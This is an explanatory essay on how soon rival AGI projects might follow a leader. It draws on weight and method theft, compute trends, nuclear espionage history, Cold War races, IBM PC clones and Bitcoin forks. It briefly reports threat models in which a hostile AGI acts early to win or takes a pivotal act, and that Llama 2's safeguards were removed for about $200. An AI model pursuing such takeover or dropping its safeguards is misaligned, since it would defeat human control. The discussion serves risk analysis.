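# Arms races, the spread of source code, and how quickly one AGI would follow another

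## Why a first AGI might soon be followed by others

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build one. Writers on AI risk often claim that other companies or states would have their own AGI within months or a few years of the first. If so, the first developer would have little time to make its system safe. Making that one system safe would also not be enough, since the next developer might take less care.

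Three drivers stand behind the claim: rivalry, copying and falling cost.

When several developers pursue the same goal at once, the others are already close when one of them reaches it. The telephone is an extreme case. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) point out in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that inventors filed its first two patent applications within three hours of each other, on 14 February 1876. They estimate that there were very roughly a hundred AI teams when they wrote, with about ten large companies doing most of the research.

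A follower can copy the leader's work instead of redoing it, by using published papers, released models, leaks or stolen material, or by imitating a finished product. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that an AGI would spread to a great many users if its makers released it or failed to guard it, because software is easy to copy and an AGI would be very useful. Its makers might release it deliberately. Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a similar intention a year later.

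A given level of capability also gets cheaper to reach every year, so a developer who cannot afford it at first may afford it later. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the think tank RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the training compute (the calculation used to train a model) needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This nearly threefold yearly reduction came from better methods alone, before any gain from cheaper chips.

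Rivalry alone would lead a few developers to follow quickly, since only a few are ever close to the leader. Falling costs would let many developers follow, but slowly. Copying can speed up both groups, though how much depends on what they obtain.

### What a rival would have to copy

Anyone with an ordinary program's source code and the right tools can produce the program, but reproducing an AGI built as a large AI model would take more than code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists seven things that jointly determine a trained model: the training code, the data, the training settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools, the hardware, and the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. None of the weights, the code or the data is enough by itself to reconstruct the model by Hatta's strict standard, an exact copy down to the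 last bit. A rival would settle for a different model that is just as capable, and for that the useful parts are the weights, the methods, the training code, the data and the software around the model.

Only the weights can be used immediately. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards. Removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees, according to AI Frontiers. Weights help much less with building the next model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee notes that they reveal the model's architecture but little else about how its makers trained it. The exception Banerjee takes most seriously is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because a thief could use it for their own research.

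*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that stealing a model's weights could erase years of technological advantage. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to think the theft would be worth less. If developers improve models by letting them compute longer on each answer instead of training bigger ones, a thief avoids the cost of training but must still pay to run the model, which would cost much more than training at the scale of a leading service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025.

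A thief who learns methods, by contrast, has no model to run but can apply them to every model built afterwards. Methods include the design of the network, ways of cleaning data, training recipes and tricks that make a trained model more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have gained no immediate benefit, but would have had an advantage in every later generation of models, provided they had the compute, data and engineers to use it.

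Methods are also the hardest part to guard. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as compact as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Staff also take secrets with them when they change employers, as Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*.

The remaining parts save work but do not supply a capability by themselves. Training code contains many of the methods in runnable form, and *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that outsiders can use it to reproduce components of a system, but they cannot train a model with it unless they also have data and chips. A dataset saves a rival the work of collecting and cleaning data, but it is useless to anyone who cannot train on it. The surrounding software (often called scaffolding or a harness) gives a model tools and lets it carry out long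 tasks. It needs a model, but that can be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Small teams could therefore use good scaffolding to get more out of a public model without training anything, a possibility that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out as a proliferation risk.

Some developers give away nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose weights, training code and training datasets are all public. A follower can download all of it and run the model immediately, but would still have to find the chips and people to train a better one.

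### One AGI or many

Kaj Sotala, in *AI risk model* (2016), set out early on what would decide between a world with one AGI and a world with several. In his model a single AGI, or a small number, is likely for a while if at least one of three conditions holds:

- the breakthrough behind it is so far from obvious that competitors need a long time to find it;
- AGI takes a great deal of hardware, and only a few organisations can afford that much;
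- regulation works, and only authorised groups may build it.

Many AGIs are likely if developers compete without effective regulation and takeoff is long. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it lasts only a few months, the first system may dominate before a second exists. Sotala adds that good containment makes many AGIs more likely, because a first system that stays contained leaves other projects time to catch up. He also draws on Nick Bostrom's point that if everyone has the same algorithms, hardware becomes the main limit.

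The hardware condition looks the best supported by the evidence so far. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most capable models of their time has grown about fivefold a year. But this suggests a few developers rather than one, since several companies can pay. Sotala himself asked how often a hidden breakthrough had ever happened outside a niche field, and left the question open.

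In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that two years after the leading actor gains the capability to destroy the world, "5 other actors" will have it too. He expects a sufficiently strong AGI to have this capability, but it is a different milestone from AGI as defined above. He states the two-year figure without qualification or derivation. Elsewhere in the essay he describes a follower arriving after six months, a year or three years, so the figure is better read as an order of magnitude than as a forecast.

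His reasons are that graphics chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors can build what only the strongest could build before. He concludes that if every leading developer held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He also concludes that a leader gains little by building something weak and safe, because someone else will build the strong version. The leader would have to use its AGI for what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one.

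The pivotal act is also one way a single AGI project could remain the only one. Turchin and colleagues list others. A superpower might add AGI to the military and intelligence advantages it already has. A commercial winner might buy up the hardware and hire away the researchers. The main players might merge their efforts into one international laboratory on the model of CERN, leaving no second project. Or the leader might pull away from the rest if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems.

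These routes would be difficult. Turchin and colleagues warn that an attempt by a US-built AGI to prevent one in China might count as an act of war under international law, and that the mere intention could provoke a pre-emptive strike. Rivals with advanced systems of their own would resist being shut down. A merger requires more trust than competitors usually have. Still, either forcible prevention or a runaway lead would counter rivalry, copying and falling costs together, whereas Sotala's conditions, such as an expensive chip or a well-kept secret, would hold off only some followers for some time.

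### Lag, and why its length matters

Lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Each follower has its own lag, which can differ from one level to the next.

Suppose the leader builds an AGI and a follower has only 1/*k* of the compute that this took. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, and the follower gets the better methods without delay, it can build its own AGI after ln *k* / ln *g* years. With the threefold yearly saving from the RAND report, this takes 2.1 years for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and 4.2 years for one with a hundredth. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, as it has in frontier training runs, the gap shrinks fifteenfold a year, so a tenfold gap closes in about ten months.

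The first result is close to Yudkowsky's two years, but the match matters little. Secrecy would lengthen the lag, a theft of weights could cut it to days, and nobody knows whether a trend measured on language models up to 2023 will hold for AGI.

A short lag is mainly a problem for safety work. A leader years ahead of its competitors has what Turchin and colleagues call a "safety time gap", in which it can test the system and fix faults before anyone overtakes it. If the lag is only a few months, the leader may lose its place by taking the same care. Sotala writes that if whoever deploys the most effective AI first can dominate the rest, developers who stop for further safety measures, or who accept safeguards that reduce performance, may never get to deploy at all. In a later essay, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he applies the same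 reasoning to the AI systems. An AGI with hostile goals and no competitor could wait until it was sure of winning, but one with a competitor might act early, despite poor odds, because waiting would also be risky.

A long lag also has a drawback, since it leaves one organisation with power that nobody can check, so some people want many AGIs. Turchin and colleagues name Elon Musk as the best-known supporter of the view that many systems could balance one another and jointly restrain any that went rogue. Sotala doubts this, and sees no reason why people would escape harm if the systems fought.

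### The chance that at least one project fails

More projects also mean more chances of a serious failure, such as losing control of an AGI. Suppose five projects each build an AGI, and each has a 10% chance of such a failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten projects, it is about 65%. The 10% is only an illustration, and racing would probably raise it. At 15% each, the chance of at least one failure among five projects would be about 56%.

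The projects may not be independent, because they may share code, and a flaw in shared code is a flaw in all of them. In 2024, for example, researchers at the security company Oligo discovered that a Meta program for running AI models on servers accepted data over the network in a way that let an attacker run commands on the machine. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* recounts how they then found nearly the same flaw in software from Nvidia and Modular and in the widely used open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The vulnerable file in SGLang opened with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) attributes at least a few of the cases to direct copying.

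Separate work does not guarantee independence either. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the task. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases, and 23 of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. Yet several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. The researchers' explanation was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people make mistakes in the same places.

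Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same developer and when they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and warns of correlated safety failures. These studies make a common weakness among AGIs plausible, but they measured errors on tests, which are very different from loss of control over an AGI.

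If the projects share flaws, and each project's own risk stays the same, at least one failure becomes less likely but failure of all five becomes more likely. Suppose a common flaw has a 5% chance of bringing down all five projects, and separate faults make up the rest of each project's 10% risk. The chance of at least one failure is then about 27.5%, compared with 41% if failures were independent, but the chance that all five fail rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20. If a single failure is already a catastrophe, shared code makes the world somewhat safer than the assumption of independence suggests. But it also makes the other AGIs less reliable for containing one that fails, because they might well be failing at the same time.

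## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The nuclear arms race is one of the best-studied cases of rivals following a leader to a new technology. The United States tested the first atomic bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, in July 1945. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had each tested one by the end of 1964. All five countries later built the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that also fuses light nuclei.

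| Country | First atomic bomb | Lag behind the US | First hydrogen bomb | Lag behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 years | 1955 | 3 years |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 years | 1957 | 5 years |
| France | 1960 | 15 years | 1968 | 16 years |
| China | 1964 | 19 years | 1967 | 15 years |

The Soviet hydrogen bomb followed the American one by either one year or three, depending on which Soviet test counts. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, lists a Soviet test in 1953, but notes that it got most of its power from fission and that the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955.

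A country that was late to develop the atomic bomb could still develop the hydrogen bomb quickly. China was the last of the five countries to test an atomic bomb, but it tested a hydrogen bomb only three years later, before France, which took eight years.

A table in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and lists Israel and South Africa with question marks. That makes at most ten states in 61 years. First tests are an imperfect measure, because a state can have a bomb without testing one.

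### Other races of the Cold War

Bostrom, a philosopher, used the table to estimate how far ahead of its rivals a leading AI project might be. He included four more technologies that the superpowers valued for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Crewed space flight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
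| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

He gives gaps of 49 months for the atomic bomb and 36 months for the hydrogen bomb. He concludes that such projects typically have a lag of a few months to a few years.

That holds only for the nearest follower. The third country usually took much longer, and in crewed space flight it took 42 years. Britain bought its 1968 missiles from the United States, so the third country to build its own was China, in 1971.

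Even the order of the first two countries can depend on which milestone one counts. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, dates the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental missile to August 1957 and the first American one to November 1958, which puts the Soviet Union fifteen months ahead. Bostrom's dates put the United States four months ahead, probably because they mark entry into service.

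Bostrom compares the lags with the possible length of an AI takeoff. Like Sotala, he expects one project to finish alone if takeoff is fast, and several to go through it together if it is slow. If the speed is in between, a modest lead could be decisive if progress speeds up towards the end. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, and the AI does most of the work of improving itself only in the last three months. A project with a six-month lead then finishes three months before its rival reaches that last stage.

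In a guest note to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. He argued that a small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

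The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did not stop the Soviet project. Members of the same reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and then quickly building more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. The monopoly at least shows that a leader may have years to act against its followers and still not do so.

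### What the Soviet spies obtained

The Soviet Union, the first country to follow the United States in building the bomb, also had the best spies. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, noted that the latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages, and a postwar Soviet estimate of the total was 10,000. Ord traces the first big success to September 1941, when John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British programme's findings. American scientists learned of those findings at about the same time or slightly later, because the head of their committee had filed the British report away without showing it to them.

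Later material came from inside Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, passed on a detailed description of the weapon in October 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had come with the British mission, supplied much fuller documents in 1945. Soviet intelligence rarely used money to recruit physicists and had more success persuading them that their help would benefit the world. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time.

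Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years, which implies that the lag would otherwise have been five or six years instead of four. Richard Rhodes, whose histories of the bomb are Ord's main source, puts the saving at two years, mainly because spies revealed a second route to bomb material in March 1943. Soviet scientists would otherwise have learned of that route only in August 1945.

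That month the United States itself gave away two valuable secrets. One was the official history of the project, which the government published to separate what its scientists could discuss from what they had to keep secret. The other was that a bomb could work. Until then, a government that paid for a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Ord compares this to an auction in which the losers also pay their bids. Hiroshima showed that a bomb programme could succeed, and the Soviet government expanded its own at once.

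Attempts at secrecy gave away information too. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of well-known physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. After the war they compared two editions of the official history line by line, found that the second left out a sentence about a technical problem, and so learned that the problem mattered.

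The spies could not supply uranium, however. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, partly to keep it from others. Soviet forces found some ore in defeated Germany, and Kurchatov thought this brought the start of the first production reactor forward by about a year. If he was right, that one find saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the espionage.

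Stolen documents could not supply the factories needed to build a bomb. In its peak year the Manhattan Project, as the American programme was called, used 0.4% of the country's economic output and 0.2% of its workforce. Separating uranium alone took about 60% of the budget. The stolen British report of 1941 had the right idea, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than forty times what it had predicted.

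### Know-how that the documents left out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the spies also missed the tacit knowledge that weapons design depends on. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because most people can do it but nobody learns it from a list of instructions.

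Their first evidence is that the physicists badly underestimated the task. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the basic physics was ready at the start, but the engineering was much harder than expected.

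Mackenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they report that the designers insisted their computer simulations did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis adds in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

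Soviet designers had Fuchs's description of the American bomb and set out to copy it, with first-rate physicists and Stalin's full support. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also began by copying, took longer than the Manhattan Project, and ended up with a noticeably different design. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that both countries reinvented the bomb more than they copied it.

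These histories do not separate the effect of tacit knowledge from that of everything else a programme needs. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which could account for much of the four years. It still finished three years before Britain, even though it worked mainly from documents. Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, although a 1946 American law cut it off from further help. Industrial effort and political priority seem to have counted for more than experienced people.

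Dennis describes a case in which materials and factories were not the obstacle. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one of them left the test tower standing. Livermore was testing new designs rather than copying old ones, but the failures still show how little the files helped people who had never built a bomb. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982. He thinks this barely sped Pakistan up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

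MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their own argument. A new programme can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is. Some of the skills also exist in civil nuclear power and other military work, and a state willing to take short cuts might build a crude weapon fairly quickly. Dennis expects a programme without the know-how to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but not to stop. He also points out that know-how can be built into a tool. A common method of copying DNA once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

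### Whether copying weapons has become harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imitating advanced weapons no longer saves time or money, because the weapons have become exponentially more complex. Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that latecomers have an advantage, since they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's new *Dreadnought* and challenged British superiority at sea. China today struggles to bring its fighter aircraft up to the American standard, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage.

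Complex weapons leave little room for error. Gilli and Gilli explain in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They say China lags in engines, stealth and aviation software. Much of the necessary skill is tacit, and in War on the Rocks they quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

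Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, largely agrees with Gilli and Gilli, but he replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that law also slows copying. Governments impose export controls because the technical barriers alone are too low, and intellectual property law keeps countries such as China from parts of the industrial base they would need. He also thinks Gilli and Gilli say too little about the arms trade. Britain, for example, got ahead of China by buying American missiles, without imitating anything.

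*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes much more of China's progress to foreign technology. It says Chinese weapons improved mainly because China combined better manufacturing with foreign components and know-how, which it obtained through trade and espionage. But a weapon can improve a great deal and still be behind the American one. The two accounts also agree on the main condition for stolen technology to help, which is that the country can already manufacture to a high standard.

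### Racing against rivals who were not racing

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, and the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. He and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941.

Germany had an atomic project, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial effort. According to Belfield, they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the labour and materials for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, also could not rule out that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Dennis writes that "only one party was actually running" in the race. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb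 to deter, and was the only scientist to resign as a result.

The same mistake recurred in the 1950s. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the threat. In June 1961 a new secret estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. In a similar, earlier scare over bombers, the United States built more than 2,500, while the Soviet Union completed only 93 of the type that had caused the alarm.

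Belfield thinks that the fear of Germany may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade, and that the missile scare may have brought the build-up of missiles forward by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. His firmer point is that neither programme stopped when the fear behind it turned out to be unfounded.

Some readers of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight. In 1941 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and the consequences of being wrong were enormous. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start. Others objected to his choice of cases, since states also underestimate their rivals. The United States, for example, expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build its first bomb, but it needed four. Belfield answered that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to measure which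 error is more common.

The imaginary race with Germany led to a real one, because the bomb that the Americans built against Germany persuaded the Soviet government to expand its own programme. The German case also suggests that the 49-month gap would have been shorter in a closer race. The Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists in 1943, when the American one was already a vast industry. In satellites and crewed flight, where both sides were well under way, the gap was at most four months, although in multiple warheads it was five years.

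### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Based on the record of the atomic spies, Ord expects an AI project's key ideas to reach its rivals between about two months and two years after each breakthrough, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. A developer who leaves safety work until the end would then have almost no lead left in which to do it. He concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, above all the many foreign communists willing to help it. AI companies also work in peacetime, and their projects are not weapons programmes. But he thinks secrets would be harder to keep in a commercial setting than in a wartime laboratory.

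A public demonstration of AGI would probably also have the effect that Hiroshima had. Every government and investor would know that AGI was achievable, and some of them would spend far more on it than before.

A paper by OpenAI on AI and international security distinguishes the resources that determine who can keep up from the pathways by which an advantage spreads. The scarce resource for the bomb was fissile material, and for AI it is mainly advanced chips. Each new bomb uses up fissile material, but chips that run one model can later run a better one. Companies also buy and rent chips for ordinary business, so a follower may already have many when it obtains the leader's model.

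The comparison with AGI fails most clearly on theft. Fuchs's documents described a bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four years and a new industry to make one. A stolen copy of an AI's weights is the finished product, identical to the original. A member of Grace's reading group argued in 2014 that a country that breaks a nuclear agreement has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, while one that breaks an AI agreement might only have to steal some "thumb drives".

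A theft from an AI company could also be much harder to detect than a bomb programme, because copying a file requires no mine or enrichment plant that a satellite could photograph. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence followed South Africa's nuclear programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and covert.

The thief would still need know-how to build the next model, as countries did to build the bomb. That know-how is probably easier to get than it was for bombs, because AI researchers can move to a competitor, while governments tried to keep weapons scientists from working for other countries. The four years that the Soviet Union needed are therefore a better guide to how long a follower might take to build its own AGI than to how soon it could run a stolen one.

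## The IBM PC, Bitcoin and Mirai: technologies copied from their code

Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages on the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build its own. When a technology consists mostly of code, a follower can skip much of that work. To copy the IBM PC, a computer launched in 1981, rivals had to rewrite only one small program. Anyone could download the code of Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009. The creators of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, published its code in 2016. All three were widely copied, but only Bitcoin stayed ahead of its copies.

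### The IBM PC and its clones

IBM gave its engineers one year to develop the PC, so they bought standard parts. The processor came from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell the system to other computer makers. The only part exclusive to IBM was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a program stored on chips that starts the computer and lets other programs use the keyboard, screen and disks.

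IBM published the complete BIOS listing, along with circuit diagrams, in an appendix to its *Technical Reference* (1981), the manual for programmers and hardware designers. David Bradley, who wrote the BIOS, told Thomsen in *IBM PC*, a 2021 interview, that the team had no time to write a proper description of the design and wanted other companies to make software and add-on hardware. TechSpot's *1980*, a history of Intel's x86 processors, instead attributes the publication to a 1956 antitrust settlement that obliged IBM to disclose its specifications. Both explanations may be true, since Bradley took no part in corporate decisions.

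Rivals wanted to copy the PC because of its software. Compaq co-founder Rod Canion recalls that nearly 300 companies were making computers at the time, each needing its own programs (*An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Internet History Podcast). Software companies wrote for the IBM PC first, so a machine that could run IBM's programs had a large library at launch. Even established makers switched to copying the PC, including Eagle Computer, which became one of the first to build a fully compatible machine (*The IBM PC, Part 2*, 2026).

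Copyright was the main obstacle, because competitors could read the BIOS listing but could not legally reuse it. According to Canion, a few companies copied from the manual anyway, and lawsuits shut them down. IBM also threatened Eagle and two other makers with legal action, and they settled.

### How a clean-room rewrite works

Compaq's solution was a clean-room rewrite: a new program that does what another does but contains none of its code. This is legal because copyright protects the text of a program and not its function. The usual procedure has five steps:

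1. A programmer reads the original code and works out what each part does.
2. The same programmer writes a specification, which lists what each function receives and what it must return.
3. A lawyer checks that the specification contains no copyrighted material.
4. Another programmer, who has never seen the original, writes new code from the specification alone.
5. The company tests the new program with existing software, and keeps a record of everything that passed between the two programmers in case it has to defend itself in court.

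Compaq's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's listing could taint the project. By printing the listing, IBM had disqualified many of the programmers who knew the PC best. Phoenix Technologies, a software company that later wrote its own BIOS, looked for people who had never programmed Intel's processors. A former Phoenix worker recalled on the mailing list classiccmp (2004) that the company found some who had worked with a Texas Instruments chip, and that their code looked appropriately odd.

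A clean room does not protect against patents, which apply even to someone who invents the same thing independently. Bradley says about eleven patents covered much of the PC. IBM licensed them cheaply at first and raised its prices in the later 1980s, mainly because many clone makers did no development of their own. By the 1990s the licences brought IBM substantial income at almost no cost.

### How quickly the clones came, and what IBM lost

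IBM put the PC on sale in August 1981. Columbia Data Products released the first clone ten months later, in June 1982. Histories usually credit Columbia with a clean-room BIOS, although Bradley remembers its machine as a line-for-line copy. By the PC's first anniversary, the trade magazine InfoWorld was reporting rumours of 60 or more compatible machines.

Most early clones ran only some of IBM's software. Canion thinks other makers stopped short of full compatibility because it was hard and slow to achieve, and they wanted to reach the market first. Compaq spent nine months on compatibility, announced its portable PC in November 1982 and sold 53,000 in the first year.

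By May 1984, Phoenix had a compatible BIOS that any manufacturer could license, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. Companies that licensed it no longer needed programmers who could write one. An article reproduced in Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS* says the market for compatibles had stayed small until then, but it relies on a Phoenix sales representative, who had an interest in that version of events.

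Bradley estimates that the published listing saved the cloners only about two months. If so, keeping it secret would hardly have helped IBM, and IBM's use of standard parts did far more to help rivals enter the market.

The clones did not hurt IBM at first. The company had sold 750,000 PCs by the end of 1983, and its PC revenue reached $4 billion in 1984, according to Hackaday's *The IBM PC That Broke IBM* (2017). Demand was so strong that dealers received 60% or less of the machines they ordered, and many customers bought clones instead.

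IBM's design came to dominate the PC market, but IBM lost its lead to other makers. *Chapter Nine* (2013), an online edition of a chapter from the early-1990s book *Accidental Empires*, puts IBM-compatible machines at about 85% of personal computers sold. That figure includes the clones, and IBM's own share had shrunk. In 1986, about five years after the original launch, Compaq overtook IBM by releasing a PC with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did. IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with the PS/2 line, which had a proprietary design, but Compaq and other makers kept developing the old one. Compaq was the world's largest PC maker by the late 1990s, and IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

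Langlois (1992), in *External Economies and Economic Progress*, argues that the microcomputer industry grew through the skills of a network of specialised companies rather than those of any large firm. Intel and Microsoft benefited because nearly every clone maker had to buy from them.

### Bitcoin and its derivatives

Bitcoin is a currency without a central bank. Computers keep a shared record of who owns which coins, and people called miners earn new coins by confirming payments. Because the software is public, a competitor can copy the code, change the name and a few settings, and launch a new currency without needing a clean room.

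Nobody launched a currency derived from Bitcoin for two years. O'Reilly's *Alternative Coins* dates the first, Namecoin, to 2011. The code was available throughout, so people probably just weren't interested in copying a currency that was still obscure. Litecoin followed in October 2011. Its developer, Charlie Lee, released the code a week before the launch so that others could prepare to mine, and by the end of 2013 it was the second-largest cryptocurrency, as Fortune's *Beyond Bitcoin* (2013) reported. By then many people were launching bogus coins to make quick money.

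The number of copies of Bitcoin depends heavily on what counts as a copy. Packt's *Alternative coins (Altcoins)* reports 19,358 copies of the code, but many belonged to people who only wanted to study or experiment with it. According to CoinJournal's *Bitcoin remains king of crypto despite 436 forks*, 436 currencies had descended directly from Bitcoin by about 2020, and 250 of those were defunct. Bitcoin still had 58% of the cryptocurrency market.

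Choi, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Attack of the Clones*, examined how much the copies had added. They took 510 currencies written in the same family of programming languages as Bitcoin and judged that at least 157 were copies of it. That is probably an undercount, because their method missed 35 of the 68 known descendants they tested it on. In about a third of the copies, at least 90% of the code was still the same as in the version of Bitcoin they came from. Of the 20 closest copies, eleven had slight changes, such as a different limit on the number of coins, and nine had no technically important changes. The developers of one, Acoin, had mainly replaced the word "bitcoin" with "acoin".

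Many people who copied the code also failed to maintain it. A copy contains the code as it stood on one day, and its developers have to add later repairs themselves. Choi and colleagues looked for eleven security flaws that Bitcoin's developers had already fixed, and 411 of the 510 currencies still had at least one. When developers did make a repair, the median delay was 16 days and the mean was 238 days.

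The closest copies of Bitcoin were the most likely to fail. By September 2021, 71% of those with at least 95% of Bitcoin's code had disappeared, gone inactive or come to be seen as scams, compared with 42% of those with less than half of it.

Even with better code, the copies would not have equaled Bitcoin, because people want a currency that others already accept, and a new one starts with no users, no merchants and few miners. Having few miners also makes a currency easier to attack. In a wave of splits in 2017 and 2018, developers tried to overcome the lack of users by copying Bitcoin's ownership record as well as its code. Everyone who held Bitcoin also received the new coin, but that did not make it worth holding. Fortune (2018) cites SegWit2x, which attracted more than 10,000 miners, as evidence that miners' support is not always enough to maintain a coin's price.

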